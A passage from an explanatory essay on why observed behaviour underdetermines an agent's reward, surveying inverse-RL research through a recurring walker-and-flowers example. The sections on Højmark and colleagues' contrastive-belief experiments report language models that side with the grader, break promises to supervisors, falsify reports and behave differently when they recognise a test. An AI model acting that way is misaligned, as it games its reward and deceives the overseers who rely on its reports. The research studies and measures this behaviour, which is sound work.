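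Cao and colleagues prove a general version for soft-optimal agents. The reward must be the same at every step, and the observer must know the final reward. The environment must also meet two conditions. There must be a step at which the agent could be in any state, and different sequences of actions must divide her time between the states in enough independent ways. If the first of these two conditions holds, her behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the second does. Kim and colleagues had published a closely related result in 2021 for environments without chance and with a final reward of zero.

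In a deterministic environment, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough if the agent can wait where she starts and can reach every other state within d steps. If she can't wait, it helps to have loops back to her starting point whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1, such as 2 and 3. When every loop has an even length, she alternates between two groups of states, and an observer could add c to the rewards in one group and subtract c/γ from those in the other without changing her behaviour.

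If the reward may change as the deadline approaches, all the ambiguity returns. The observer also has to watch many runs, since each run contains every step only once. A deadline doesn't help the neighbour either, because the walker tramples the flowers on her last morning in town as she did on every other morning.

### Opponents who respond

A person's surroundings may consist largely of what other people do. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies a *leader* who commits to a strategy and a *follower* who responds to it. In its main example, rangers plan patrols and poachers then decide where to hunt. The rangers want to learn what the poachers care about so they can plan better patrols.

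Suppose the rangers patrol a certain site on half of all nights. A poacher who values a successful hunt there at 10 and being caught at −4 expects 3 from a hunt, and so does one who values success at 6 and doesn't mind being caught. The rangers can't tell the two apart by watching them, however long they watch, if the patrol rate stays the same. If they patrol the site on 90% of nights, the first poacher expects −2.6 and has a reason to stay away, while the second still expects 0.6.

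Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method that uses only responses to one fixed strategy can guarantee the leader a nearly optimal plan, however many responses it uses. Their own method repeatedly changes the leader's strategy, each time choosing the one whose response should be most informative. The leader's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve the loss. No method can improve on that rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In a simulated nature reserve, their method roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, including some that learned from poachers and rangers who were already playing an equilibrium.

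The guarantee requires an initial exploration phase that can be very long. It also assumes that the follower responds to each strategy without considering what the leader will learn from the response. A poacher who knew that the rangers were studying him might avoid his favourite site until they had finished.

### Changing beliefs

An agent acts on its beliefs about its surroundings, so an experimenter can change those beliefs without changing the surroundings. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

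Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the same outputs satisfy the developers and score well. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, they gave models the false belief that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

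The researchers began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression or a longer loop. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred the compact form and users preferred loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the first used the compact form more often than the second, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

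The researchers first tried changing one belief at a time, but this failed because a model that learns that the grader likes compact code may conclude that users like it too, and write it for their sake. In one preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Giving the grader and another authority opposite preferences in the same set of documents blocks this inference.

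They also had reason to keep the new information out of the model's instructions, because when they included it there, models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and chose what they predicted the examiners wanted to see.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

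They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, a run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided more with the grader at later stages, though the rise was clear in some sets and doubtful in others. Little changed when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership.

Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, even though it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

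| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preference. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. The method also detected when a model had been deliberately trained to cheat. In a test of programming style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests shifted by 86.

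These results may not apply to every model trained this way. In December 2026, vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one authority.

Their definition deliberately leaves open whether a model wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Both kinds of model side with the grader in these tests. To distinguish them, an experimenter would need a situation in which approval no longer served that other purpose.

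### What experiments leave joined

No experiment can separate winning at chess from the opponent's losing. Other effects can be separated from a goal, but the tests may be more harmful or expensive than people will accept. To learn whether a doctor minds causing pain, someone could offer her two equally effective treatments, one of them needlessly painful, and see which she gives her patients, but some patients might then suffer needlessly. Rangers who leave part of a reserve unguarded to see where poachers go may lose animals. Even harmless tests can be expensive. For the programming-style experiment alone, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each of the four o3 models. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert adapt as the surroundings change by themselves, which costs less, but the observer can't choose which changes occur.

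The theorems also assume that the agent wants the same things in every environment, but building a path that avoids the flowers may itself cause the walker to start caring about them.

Varying the training environment also cannot distinguish an agent that pursues reward from one that pursues the thing being rewarded. Scattering the coins in CoinRun broke the link between the coin and the end of the level, but every coin still brought a reward. An agent that pursued reward would have done as well as one that pursued coins, however the levels were designed. Højmark and colleagues make this point about language models. If a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, it scores well in each new environment, and training cannot penalise its motive.

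More variety could even make matters worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, for a fixed amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose 100,000 training attempts are divided equally among environments, and a habit is rewarded in only one of them. The habit has 10,000 chances to be rewarded if there are ten environments, but only ten chances if there are 10,000. Seeking reward can be rewarded in all 100,000 attempts in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even when it is very rare at the start.

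A trait can also spread without being rewarded itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. In its simulation, a simple learner was rewarded for the quality of its actions, and a trait that merely tended to accompany quality also became more common.

Testing a model with contrastive beliefs can reveal reward-seeking that varied training leaves in place, because the beliefs change what the model expects the grader to reward. Using the test to correct the model is harder, because if developers penalise models that side with the grader, passing the test is itself rewarded, which gives a reward-seeking model a reason to pass.

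## Assumptions that choose between the remaining rewards

The neighbour may have to decide what the walker values before anyone builds a path round the flowers. While the short path is the only one, he can infer from her record that her weights on arriving and trampling add up to 3, but he needs an assumption to choose a single pair of weights. If he picks a bad assumption, watching her for longer on that path won't correct it.

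### What other people are like

A Bayesian prior lets him use what he knows about people in general. Suppose he has seen many other commuters who had a choice of paths. Of every 100 whose weights added up to 3, 90 didn't care about flowers, nine disliked trampling them and one enjoyed it. If he has no reason to think this woman unusual, those are his odds for her too, and his best single guess is that she doesn't care.

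That guess is wrong for ten commuters in 100. As in the earlier garden calculation, the record determines only the total, and the prior determines how it is divided, however long the gardener watches. The method works for typical people but fails for the rare vandal the gardener is worried about.

### Few changes and few features

An agent who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study a harder version of this ambiguity, in which the agent's reward can change over time. An observer then has to infer a separate reward for every state at every time step, instead of one for every state. To narrow the possibilities, Shehab et al. propose assuming either that the reward changes only rarely or that it is a combination of a few features, which the program has to discover.

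If the reward is assumed to change rarely, their program works backwards from the last time step, looking for a constant reward that explains the agent's choices over the longest possible final stretch. When no constant reward can explain a longer stretch, the program records a change and begins a new one. Shehab and colleagues prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes, and that the computing time stays manageable as the problem grows. Finding the fewest features is harder because it means minimising the *rank* of the rewards, the number of independent patterns needed to build them all, so they solve an easier problem that approximates it.

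Suppose the soft-optimal walker goes out on 88% of mornings until March and on 95% after that. The total of her weights has risen from 3 to 4, and a program that assumes changes are rare infers a single change, in March. Either weight could have risen, since she may have found a better job at the other end of the line or quarrelled with the gardener. If she had instead found the job and grown fond of the flowers at the same time, one weight might have risen by 1 while the other fell by 1. Her behavior would then have stayed the same, and the program would have found no change.

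Assuming that the reward has few features doesn't determine how the total is divided between arriving and trampling either. The two happen together, so a single feature that stands for both explains her behaviour every morning, and the assumption gives no reason to split it. That feature is enough to predict what she does on the short path, but it gives the wrong answer about a clean path if she minds trampling the flowers.

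### Rewards that ignore the action

Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Justin Fu and colleagues (2018) developed adversarial IRL. According to Shehab and colleagues, this method often selects a state-only reward because such a reward should carry over better to new environments.

In the earlier example with two states, the agent left A for B 80% of the time, and the table listed four rewards that explained this equally well. Only one of them gives going and staying the same reward, and under that one the agent goes purely for the sake of B. The assumption therefore implies that people never value an act for its own sake. That is plausible for most commuters, but if someone walks to the station because she enjoys walking, the assumption wrongly attributes her enjoyment to the station.

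Assuming that rewards depend only on the state also fails to show whether she values trampling the flowers or catching the train. If she tramples the flowers just as she arrives at the station, one state contains both. If the flower bed is a separate state and she can't turn back from it, her choice depends only on the reward of the bed plus 0.9 times the reward of the station. Rewards of 0 for the bed and 10 for the station therefore produce the same behaviour as rewards of 9 for the bed and 0 for the station. The assumption helps when she could linger on the way, as the agent in the corridor could.

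### An action with a known reward

Economists often fix the reward of one action in each state. Van der Laan and colleagues give the example of an "outside option", such as not buying anything, whose reward a researcher may reasonably set to zero. In the garden example, the outside option is staying at home. The neighbour sees that the walk is worth 2 more to her than staying at home, and he gets a total of 3 for the two weights only because he assumes that staying at home is worth 0. If she enjoys a morning in bed and staying at home is worth 1 to her, the total is 4.

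Assuming a value for a reference action therefore fixes the total, and any error in that value carries over to the total. It doesn't determine how the total divides between arriving and trampling, because staying at home involves neither. Stepping on the flower bed and going home again would be a more useful reference action, but a neighbour who knew what that was worth to her would already know how she felt about the flowers.

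The choice of convention can change predictions a great deal. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method by fixing the *average* reward in each state under some reference policy. In the two-state example, suppose the average reward in each state is zero for someone who chooses actions by tossing a coin. Going then has a reward of 1.44 and staying in A has −1.44, so if someone locks the door, the agent should try it about 18 times for each time she stays put. Setting the reward for staying to zero fits her behaviour just as well, but gives a ratio of nearly eight million to one.

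### Keeping every candidate

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to choosing a candidate at all. Most existing methods, they argue, pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and then act as if it were the true one, without estimating how much this could cost. They propose to keep the whole set and choose the decision x that solves

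minimise over x: the maximum of L(r, x) over all feasible rewards r

Here L(r, x) is the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. The smallest worst-case loss, called the *uninformativeness* of the data for a given use, measures how poorly the data serve that use. Skalse and colleagues' test shows only whether the candidate rewards disagree about a use, not by how much.

Suppose a robot will make the journey for the walker, and the long path, with its cost of 3, has just opened. The neighbour is sure that the walker's weight on trampling lies between −3 and 3. The short path is worth 2 to her whatever the weights are. The long path is worth 3 to her if the weight is −3, meaning she hates trampling as much as possible, and −3 if the weight is 3. A robot that always takes the short path could lose 1 compared with the best choice, and one that always takes the long path could lose 5. The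 most cautious policy is to take the short path five times in six and the long one otherwise, which limits the expected loss to 5/6. If the only alternative to the short path were staying at home, the worst-case loss would be zero, because the short path is better under every candidate reward.

Worst-case reasoning is sensitive to far-fetched candidate rewards. If the neighbour allowed her weight on trampling to be as low as −100, the most cautious robot would take the long path about 95% of the time, even though her behaviour had not changed. Lazzati and Metelli choose by the worst case because they assume the observer has no probabilities for the candidates. An observer who trusted his prior could average over the candidates instead and give the extreme ones little influence.

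If the decision is which reward to report, the cautious answer is the centre of the feasible set, the point that minimises the greatest distance to any candidate. With limits of −3 and 3, the centre is 3 for arriving and 0 for trampling. This is the innocent explanation, but it is the centre only because the limits are symmetric. The centre may also lie outside the set. Suppose the neighbour knows that she has exactly one motive, so the weights are either 3 and 0 or 0 and 3. The centre is then 1.5 and 1.5, which he knows to be false. It is still the safest report by this standard, because it is off by about 2.1 in either case, while choosing the wrong candidate would be off by about 4.2.

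### Instructions as evidence

Sometimes people write down what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot. She thinks about the situations in which she expects to use it and checks that the robot behaves well there. They argue that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the one she intended, and should interpret it in the light of those situations. In their model,

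P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true worth of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. If two written rewards would produce the same behaviour in training, the model makes her equally likely to write either, so the robot learns nothing from her choice between them.

Suppose the walker programs a robot to make the trip, gives it 3 for arriving and 0 for trampling, and has only the short path in mind. The robot would have behaved the same way if she had written 4 and −1, so under this model it can't infer from the zero whether she cares about the flowers. Inverse reward design therefore doesn't select a candidate here, but it keeps the robot from treating a zero she may never have thought about as evidence that she doesn't care.

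In one of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, then runs IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour. The limits of IRL therefore apply to written rewards too.

They tested this on small maps of dirt, grass and a target. In one test, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every square in training. The new maps also contained lava, which looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its written reward literally could head for the lava. A robot using their method treated rewards based on either sensor as equally likely, planned for the worst of them, and headed for the target, where both sensors agreed. The method did less well in a more realistic test in which a program first sorted each square into a known terrain type.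 The sorting transformed the raw sensor readings, which made it harder for the robot to find a reward that matched the training behaviour and to judge how unsure to be about that reward.

Planning for the worst also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. The results also depend on what the robot compares its options with. If it measures everything relative to one particular action, it will stick to that action unless every candidate reward favours another. Lazzati and Metelli's planning loss avoids this difficulty by comparing each decision with the best one available. Sometimes the designer means exactly what she writes. If the walker had considered the long path and still written 0 for the flowers, a cautious robot could take detours she doesn't want.

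### An unbroken vase and a flattened flower bed

People also leave traces of their preferences in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room where a woman called Alice has been living. A fragile vase stands intact in the middle of the floor. Alice tells the robot to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase. The paper's program calculates the probability, under different rewards, of the histories that could have produced the room's present state, and searches for the reward that makes that state most probable.

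Suppose Alice has two equally quick routes across the room, and one of them breaks the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes that route half the time, and the vase has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five trips. If she cares a lot, it almost certainly survives. An intact vase is therefore about 32 times as likely if she cares a lot as if she doesn't, so it is evidence that she cares, even though the robot has never seen her move.

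If the walker has to cross a flower bed, the flowers will be flat after five trips whether she hates trampling them, doesn't care or enjoys it, so the odds don't change. If the neighbour found a single rose standing among the footprints, he would learn something about how she felt about it, since a careless walker would probably have trodden on it. A trace is evidence of a preference only if someone with a different preference would probably have left a different trace.

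A vase in a far corner fails this test as well. In another room, no sensible route from Alice's starting point passes the vase, so it would have stayed intact whether or not she cared about it. The program gave the vase almost no weight, and the robot broke it on the way to its own goal. When the program wasn't given Alice's starting point, its calculation included routes that would have broken the vase, and the robot then avoided the vase.

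In one of their tests, a robot finds a toy train running and one battery gone, because running the train uses up batteries. The program infers that Alice wants the train to run and also that she wants fewer batteries. Shah and colleagues call the two preferences "nearly indistinguishable". The mistake did no harm in the test, because putting a battery in the train satisfied both preferences, but a robot with the same reward might throw away spare batteries if it could.

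The program also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too high, the program assigns a higher probability to her having protected the vase, because the vase seems to have survived for longer. But it may infer that she cares little about apples, because she has picked only two in that time. The method also assumes that the robot has an accurate model of how its surroundings work and that someone has listed the relevant features. It would not detect that people value things they did nothing to bring about, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere, an example Shah and colleagues give.

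### When nobody knows how the agent thinks

These assumptions are all about what the walker wants. The neighbour has also assumed that she acts on her wants fairly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption and describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. In their setup, the observer knows the person's policy perfectly and has to split it into a reward and a planner.

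Without further assumptions, every reward is possible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument begins with the fact that any pair that fits already contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to build each of these pairs:

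- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces this policy whatever the reward is.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each state and 0 for anything else, and she considers only the present step.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the worst action for the present step.

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation, but none is useful to someone who wants to help her. A fourth pair is more troubling, because a helper who believed it would do the opposite of what she wants. It combines her true reward, with the sign reversed, and her true planner, changed to reverse the sign back before using the reward. In the garden example, this pair describes a woman who hates catching trains and consistently chooses what she likes least. The description is only slightly longer than the true one and fits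 her behavior just as well.

The reversed pair produces the same behaviour as the true one in every environment, so adding a new path wouldn't expose the error. The experiments that separated arriving from trampling depended on knowing how she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem for the case where every reward remains possible. It shows that, whatever a helper does, under some reward it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

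The result depends on the programming language. A contrived language could use the symbol "0" for the true pair, which would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, where operations such as changing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general.

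They also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the useless ones, because the true planner would have to record in detail how people go wrong. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and individuals, and someone may change their answer after hearing an argument. A pair that matched one person's judgements would therefore contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy.

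A critic can reply that the shortest description of the walker's behaviour may well derive it from her actual wants and habits. Each useless pair would then have to repeat the same calculation and add a few lines, making it slightly longer than the true pair. Under the standard form of this prior, every extra bit halves the probability, so ten extra bits would make a pair about a thousand times less likely. The critic can add that the same argument would count against preferring simple laws in physics, a preference that has served physicists well. Someone could describe the history of the universe as a complete list of events with no laws, and the shortest program for the list would be only a little longer than the laws that generate it.

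The answer depends on whether anything in the brain resembles a reward function with a planner attached. If nothing does, the shortest description of behaviour will be about something else, perhaps neurons. Any sensible planner-reward pair then has to be added to that description in full detail, which makes it more complex than the useless pairs. Even a perfect description of the brain might not be enough to identify the right pair. In a comment on a later post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether such a model would help, and guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless someone also had a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

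People still infer one another's preferences, and they often agree about what those preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what people are likely to want or which ways of acting are reasonable.

### The presumption of innocence

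Psychologists have looked for such assumptions in young children. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) describes studies in which infants watched an experimenter pull a cloth until the toy on it came within reach. The experimenter ended up with both the cloth and the toy, so either could have been the goal. Sommerville and Woodward found in 2005 that 10-month-olds could take either to be the goal, while 12-month-olds took it to be the toy. Sommerville and Crane found in 2009 that 10-month-olds also took the toy to be the goal after first seeing the experimenter reach directly for it.

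The younger infants needed evidence about this particular person from a situation where the toy came without the cloth. Levine and colleagues suggest that by 12 months infants expect people in general to want objects that are out of reach. They point out that assuming people act efficiently would not have been enough, because an action can efficiently produce two effects at once.

They propose a similar expectation about good and bad effects. When an act has both, people presume that the agent intended the good effect and not the bad one, unless there is evidence otherwise. They tested this *good intention prior* by telling adults a version of the trolley problem, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also used. A man throws a switch, which saves five people and kills one. One group heard nothing about his intention, another heard that he meant to save the five, and a third heard that he meant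 to kill the one. Participants then said whether he threw the switch to save the people on the main track or to kill the person on the side track.

A participant might have reasoned that a man who liked killing would have let the trolley hit the five, so in a second experiment throwing the switch saved one person and killed five. In a third experiment, preschoolers heard about a girl who puts up a gate to stop a squirrel. The gate saves five children's cookies, but the squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. The preschoolers said whether the girl had made that child sad on purpose. The table gives the share of each group whose answer favoured the good intention. After exclusions, the three experiments had 169 adults, 165 adults and 133 children, respectively.

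| Experiment | Heard nothing about the intention | Heard that it was good | Heard that it was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, five saved and one killed | 98% | 98% | 33% |
| Adults, one saved and five killed | 95% | 98% | 18% |
| Children, five cookies saved and one lost | 66% | 60% | 14% |

People who heard nothing about the intention answered much like people who heard that it was good. For the adults in the first experiment, the results were about 15 times as probable under the assumption that these two groups answered at the same rate as under the assumption that their rates were unrelated. For the children the ratio was only about 3, and a third of those who heard nothing about the intention thought that the girl had acted on purpose. The adults had to choose between saving and killing, so they could not answer that the man wanted both.

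People can presume that someone means well and still disapprove of what he does. Among adults who heard nothing, 72% thought it permissible to save five people if one died as a result, and only 30% thought it permissible to save one if five died as a result, although nearly all of them believed the man was trying to save someone.

In the garden example, the good intention prior selects the explanation that the woman is catching a train. The prior is wrong about anyone who uses a respectable purpose as cover. It also does little to determine her weight on trampling, because her intention leaves that open. Levine and colleagues note that their participants may not be typical. The preschoolers came mostly from one county in New Jersey and from fairly stable, non-violent homes, and children who see more deliberate harm might make a different assumption.

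Joshua Knobe found that people are more inclined to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good, which seems to point the other way. Suppose the walker announces that she doesn't care what happens to the flowers as long as she catches her train. On Knobe's finding, people would tend to say she ruined the flowers intentionally. If her boots instead loosened the soil and the flowers grew better as a result, people would be less willing to say she had helped them intentionally.

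Levine and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile this with their own results. First, the agent in Knobe's stories says openly that she doesn't care about the side effect. Later studies indicate that people treat such a statement as extra information, and that it makes bad effects seem more intended but not good ones. Levine and colleagues' participants in the first group had no such information. Second, the wording of the question matters. Knobe's effect is much weaker when researchers ask whether it was the agent's *intention* to bring about the effect than when they ask whether she did it *intentionally*. A person can do something intentionally without intending it, as with Anscombe's man at the pump.

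The point about wording fits the adults better than the children. The adults answered a question about why the man threw the switch. The children had to say whether the girl made a child sad "on purpose", which is closer to "intentionally", and most of them still said no. The main reason for the children's answers must then be that the girl never said she didn't care. Researchers could check this by retelling the cookie story and having the girl say she doesn't care.
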